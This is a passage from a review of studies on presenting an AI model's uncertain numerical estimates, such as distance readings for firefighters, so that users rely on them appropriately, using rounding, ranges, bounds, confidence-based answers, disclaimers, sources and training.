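| Recalled the number to within 10% | 49% | 68% |
| Worked out the answer to within 10% | 27% | 60% |
| Median time for the recall questions | 70 s | 62 s |
| Median time for the calculations | 47 s | 44 s |

Rounding also saved time, so it is one of the few remedies that don't slow down a hurried user. It probably helps less with a spoken distance, because "3.02" is much easier to remember than "41,282". It could help more when a firefighter has to remember several distances or subtract one from another. Nguyen and colleagues had also adjusted the figures so that rounding never changed one by more than 10%, and they tested memory, not whether people acted sensibly on what they read.

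Users may not ask for the rounding they need. In a follow-up survey, 72 people rated different roundings of numbers in made-up newspaper quotes, and about 80% found two or three leading digits acceptable. For a distance of about 3 metres, that would allow "3.0" or "3.02", both more precise than a standard deviation of 0.25 metres justifies.

Fixed rounding also can't show how accurate a particular reading is. If an assistant says "about 3 metres" for both a good camera reading and a guess from a photograph, the firefighter is no longer misled by false precision but still can't tell which figure is more accurate. Rounding also causes problems near the edge of a step. A reading of 3.45 metres becomes "3 metres" when rounded to the nearest metre, but the chance that the true distance is between 2.5 and 3.5 metres is only 58%.

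### Ranges make advice more acceptable

A range shows the error, but developers might fear that users will ignore an assistant that expresses uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons tested this in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023), which reports 12 studies with 17,615 people. Most participants predicted the results of upcoming games. They then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser, either alone or with a confidence interval, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In most studies, they chose whether to submit their own prediction or the adviser's, and they earned money for accuracy.

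People followed the advice more often when it included an interval in 11 of the 12 studies. The difference was significant in seven, but usually small, at around 3 percentage points. In a study of predicted deaths from COVID-19, the weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.52. The fear of losing users therefore seems misplaced, at least for forecasts, which people know are uncertain. People might react differently to a range from a measuring instrument, because they expect it to give a definite answer.

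Making people more willing to follow advice helps only if the advice is good. In one of the studies, some of the 1,205 participants received forecasts from a sound model and others received forecasts that the researchers had distorted at random. Participants followed the sound forecasts about 8 points more often, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Adding an interval made participants slightly more likely to follow the forecasts, but the increase was practically the same for sound and distorted forecasts (the test for a difference gave p = 0.965).

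The interval in that study, however, could not have helped anyone tell good advice from random advice, because it had the same width for both, nine hits either side of the best guess in a baseball game. A depth camera that reported "2.9 to 3.1 metres" in a clear room and "1 to 5 metres" in front of a glass door would help users judge how far to trust each reading, but none of the 12 studies tested ranges that widened with uncertainty like this. One study compared 75% and 95% intervals and found that people followed the advice equally often with either. That is the right response, since both intervals described the same uncertainty, but people who ignored the width would have done the same.

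An exploratory analysis by Gaertig and Simmons is more worrying for the firefighter, because it found that the interval had the strongest effect on people whose own prediction fell outside it. In a study where the adviser's guesses were random, these people chose the adviser's guess 58.8% of the time when they saw the interval and 45.8% of the time when they did not. On average, participants in that study would have done better with their own predictions.

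In the earlier example, the victim is 6 metres away, but the camera measures a door frame at about 3. A firefighter who has guessed 5.5 metres hears "between 2.5 and 3.5", which is well below their guess. The gap should make them look again, but they may instead conclude that their own guess was hopeless. The range accounts for the camera's ordinary errors but not for the chance that it has measured the wrong thing.

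### Bounds for a particular decision

A firefighter with a decision to make often needs only one end of the range. Someone who has to keep clear of a gas tank needs to know how near it could be, and someone with a short rope needs to know how far away the victim could be. If the errors follow a bell curve, the one-sided 95% bounds are:

lower bound = reading − 1.645 × SD

upper bound = reading + 1.645 × SD

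For a reading of 3.0 metres and an SD of 0.25, the lower and upper bounds are 2.59 and 3.41 metres. The assistant should round the lower bound down and the upper bound up, which gives "at least 2.5 metres" for keeping clear and "at most 3.5 metres" for reach. Rounding in the safe direction also leaves some room for small consistent errors. In the robot experiment, the assistant probably put the manikin at roughly 2.97 metres when it was at 3.22, but "at most 3.5 metres" would still have been true.

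A bound is short enough to say in a hurry, and it becomes looser as the reading becomes less certain. With an SD of 0.5 metres, the same reading gives "at least 2 metres" and "at most 4 metres". With an SD of 2 metres, the lower bound falls below zero, so the assistant can't say anything useful about keeping clear, and the firefighter needs to know that.

To choose a useful bound, however, the assistant needs information about the user's purpose. "At most 3.5 metres" does not help someone approaching a gas tank, who needs to know how close it could be, and a listener who misses the words "at most" may picture the tank half a metre farther away than the camera's best estimate. Developers could avoid this by having the user ask about the decision, for example whether a 4-metre rope will reach. No experiment cited here has tested whether people under pressure use one-sided bounds correctly or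 treat the bound as the distance.

Bounds can also be wrong because the camera has measured the wrong object, although usually only one of the two is. If it has measured a door frame in front of the victim, "at most 3.5 metres" is false but "at least 2.5 metres" is still true. If it has measured a wall behind the victim, the lower bound is false instead. Naming the object ("the door frame is at most 3.5 metres away") would expose the mistake if the software has identified the object correctly.

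### Coarser answers when the model is unsure

All of this assumes that the standard deviation of the assistant's estimates is available. It usually isn't for a model that estimates distances from pictures, so another approach is to train the model to give less precise answers when its confidence is lower. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) does this with questions about when and where famous people were born and died.

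The researchers first asked each model the same question 20 times. They then trained it to give the most precise answer that at least 16 of the 20 responses supported. For example, if the responses disagreed on the day and month of Einstein's birth but nearly all implied 1879, they taught the model to answer 1879. If even the least precise answer lacked that much support, they taught the model to reply that it didn't know. They left out questions with too few usable responses. After training, the model answers each question once, so the user doesn't have to wait for 20 attempts.

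To score the results, Ellinger and Groh needed a measure that rewards detail but punishes false detail. They gave a correct answer credit for how much it narrows down the possibilities:

credit = log(uncertainty before / uncertainty after) / log(uncertainty before / uncertainty at the finest level)

A wrong answer scores −1 and no answer scores 0. Date scores are based on an uncertainty of 1,000 years with no answer and one day with the most precise answer. A correct century then earns 0.18, a correct decade 0.36, a correct year 0.54 and a correct day 1. A model that is certain of the year should therefore guess the day only if it has at least a 77% chance of being right.

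The table gives average scores for dates, multiplied by 100. The last column shows what the untrained model would have scored if the researchers had reduced all its more precise answers to whichever single level of precision, such as the year, worked best.

| Model | Before training | After training | Best single level |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 29.6 | 15.0 |
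| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 | 37.5 | 29.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 15.5 | 29.9 |

Training raised every model's score for dates. It also raised the three smaller models' scores for places, but slightly lowered that of Gemma, the largest. Giving only the year would have improved Gemma's date score much more than training did. Its score for places rose from 19.2 to 33.0 when a prompt asked it to be only as specific as it could reliably be. The same prompt did little for the other models and sometimes lowered their scores.

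The training also carried over to other kinds of factual question, where all four models gave coarser answers more often when the original model had been less confident. But Gemma often gave wrong answers where the original model had declined to answer. On one set of these questions, this happened in 916 of the 1,103 cases in which an automatic comparison rated the original model's answer better. A firefighter would be worse off with a model that said "a few metres" when it should have said that it couldn't see the victim.

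To illustrate, we can adapt the scoring rule to distances. Suppose the victim could be anywhere within 10 metres and the most precise answer is to the nearest centimetre. The table gives the expected score for each way of wording a reading of 3 metres.

| SD of the assistant's errors | "3.00 metres" | "3.0 metres" | "3 metres" | "I can't tell" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 m | −0.61 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0 |
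| 0.25 m | −0.97 | −0.74 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 2 m | −1.00 | −0.97 | −0.74 | 0 |

The best wording is "3.0 metres" for the most accurate assistant, "3 metres" for the middle one and "I don't know" for the worst. But the rule is flawed for this purpose because it penalises an error of 6 centimetres as severely as one of 6 metres. A usable version would have to account for the size of the error.

A more basic limit, which Ellinger and Groh acknowledge, is that agreement between answers is not evidence that they are true. If a VLM repeats a few common distances, as the ones Bhat and Yamasaki tested did, twenty of its answers could easily agree on a wrong distance.

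### Showing where the doubt lies

An assistant can also leave its answer unchanged and mark the doubtful parts. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of showing uncertainty on 192 people, who each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model. The model was wrong on four of them. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw uncertain words shaded in red. A fourth group saw no sign of uncertainty.

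Shading individual words to show uncertainty made people agree with the model more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% for people who were shown no uncertainty. Agreement rose by similar amounts whether the model's answers were correct (from 82.7% to 88.6%) or wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%). Perhaps people assumed the unshaded words had been verified, though the study did not test this.

Scores for each step did not change how often people agreed with the model, but they discouraged checking. People who saw them clicked on the model's links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for those who saw no uncertainty, and ran fewer web searches. One participant explained that the tool had already summarised the key information. People who saw the scores were also less confident in their own answers.

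None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, and none significantly changed how long people took. The displays may have failed because the scores behind them were poor. Two of the displays relied on the model's own statements of how sure it was, and such statements are often overconfident. The researchers also used a different method to calculate each kind of score, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the level of detail from the effect of the method.

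A spoken distance has hardly any parts to mark as uncertain. The closest equivalent would be to give separate confidence levels for the object's identity and its distance, as in "probably the victim, about 3 metres". That would draw attention to the more dangerous of the two errors. But people in this experiment sometimes treated a display of doubt as a substitute for checking, and a firefighter might do the same with "probably".

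### Disclaimers, withheld answers and sources

The 400-person experiment mentioned earlier comes closest to the firefighter's task, because half of it involved estimating a quantity by eye. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, showed people photographs of two jars, one with 403 chickpeas and the other with 856 jellybeans. Participants guessed the number, read advice from GPT-4o that could be far too low, about right or far too high, and guessed again. They also answered two logic questions in the same way. Some saw plain advice, while others saw it with a reminder to verify the information, with uncertain words highlighted, or without the last step of the calculation, so they had to work out the advised figure themselves.

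The table shows how often people followed the advice for the jars when doing so would have improved their estimate and when it would not have. It leaves out cases where the advice was close to the person's first guess.

| Form of the advice | Moved over halfway to helpful advice | Moved over halfway to unhelpful advice | Adopted unhelpful advice in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 61% | 32% |
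| With a reminder to verify | 74% | 53% | 21% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 80% | 58% | 23% |
| Final figure left out | 45% | 45% | 33% |

The reminder significantly reduced how often people adopted unhelpful figures in full, but they also seemed to adopt helpful ones less often (39%, down from 47%, a difference that could be due to chance). Leaving out the final figure made people follow both bad and good advice less, and at the halfway mark they no longer distinguished between the two. Leaving it out also nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice relative to their first guess. None of the changes significantly improved people's ability to tell good figures from bad ones in this task.

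Participants' guesses were off by 45.7% on average before the advice and by 47.0% after it. If they had always picked the better of their own guess and the model's, the average error would have fallen to 29.0%.

The reminder did better on the logic questions, where it was the only change that significantly improved the balance between following good and bad advice. It also takes almost no time to read. But each participant saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues caution that people learn to ignore a warning that never changes. A firefighter who hears "please verify this distance" after every reading would probably stop listening within a day.

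People can check an answer that comes with a source. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model. When the model explained its answers, people relied more on both the correct and the incorrect ones. When it gave links to sources, they relied more on the correct answers and less on the incorrect ones. Explanations that contradicted themselves also reduced reliance on incorrect answers, so people respond to signs of trouble they can see. This result is less certain, because only 3 of the 12 explanations for incorrect answers contained a contradiction.

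An assistant can explain a distance by saying it was "measured by the depth camera", but that would sound just as convincing if the camera had measured a door frame instead of the intended object. A picture with the measured spot marked is the closest thing to a source, and it would show a firefighter at a glance if the mark was on the wrong object. A light projected onto the measured object would do the same without a screen. Neither would reveal an error of 25 centimetres, and both are useless in smoke too thick to see through. No one appears to have tested a marked picture against a spoken distance alone, but the picture is the only remedy in this section aimed directly at the largest errors.

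### When a check is worth the seconds

Some designs make people think by delaying the advice or by asking for their own estimate first. Bo and colleagues required a first estimate in every condition, so their experiment can't show what effect this had. Their results suggest that it isn't enough to prevent over-reliance, because participants still moved most of the way to unhelpful advice 61% of the time.

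The puzzle experiment described earlier gives a better idea of the delay. Hurried people who had to answer first followed fewer poor recommendations, but they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. Guessing a distance is much quicker than solving a puzzle, so a firefighter might lose only a second or two.

Whether even that is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant makes large errors. Leaving aside the time lost to false alarms, a check saves time on average if:

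chance of a large error × chance that the check catches it × time lost by acting on it > time the check takes

Suppose going to the wrong place wastes a minute, and a two-second glance catches 80% of such errors. The glance then saves time on average if more than about 4% of readings are badly wrong. A second reading from the 30-second prototype would save time only if more than 62% were badly wrong, even if it caught just as many errors. If a wrong reading could lead to a death, a glance is worthwhile even when errors are much rarer.

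A first estimate also depends on how well the firefighter can see. In thick smoke, making a firefighter guess before seeing the assistant's number would take time and catch few errors.

Simply delaying the number has a further drawback. The distance changes as the firefighter moves, so the assistant would have to take its reading after the pause. One untested option is to name the object first ("person, left of the window") and give the distance a second later, so that the firefighter looks towards the object before hearing a number.

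### Practice with known errors

Training requires time and effort before an emergency rather than during one. Responders could estimate distances in a practice building, hear the assistant's figures, and then be told the true values, which they seldom learn at work. The research reviewed here includes no study of such training, and the most closely related evidence is mixed.

In three of their baseball studies, Gaertig and Simmons showed some participants an adviser's forecasts for 15 recent games next to the results. This made people about 5 percentage points less likely to follow a sound model in one study and about 4 points less likely to follow a random adviser in another. Seeing the record seems to have made them more wary in general, without helping them tell good advice from bad. In the remaining study, it made people 9 points more likely to follow a sound model, possibly because they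 had not known how many hits a game usually has.

However, the participants had not predicted those past games themselves, so they could see that the adviser made mistakes but not whether their own would have been bigger. A trainee who guesses 4 metres, hears 3 from the assistant and then measures 3.2 learns the size of both errors, and needs to know both to decide how much weight to give the assistant's estimates. In Shaw and Nave's reasoning experiment, immediate feedback combined with payment did help people to reject a chatbot's wrong answers.

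A trainee who checks 20 readings with a tape measure can estimate the SD of an assistant's ordinary errors to within roughly a third. Rare errors take many more readings to detect. If the assistant measures the wrong object in 2% of its readings, the trainee has a 67% chance of seeing no such error in 20 readings, and would need about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Instructors would therefore have to plant wrong-object errors, ideally in places where they often happen, such as glass doors, cluttered rooms and doorways. They should also tell trainees how rare these errors are in normal use, because someone who sees five in an afternoon could end up trusting a usually correct instrument too little. Crews would also need to repeat at least some of the practice after each software update, since an update can change which scenes the assistant gets wrong.
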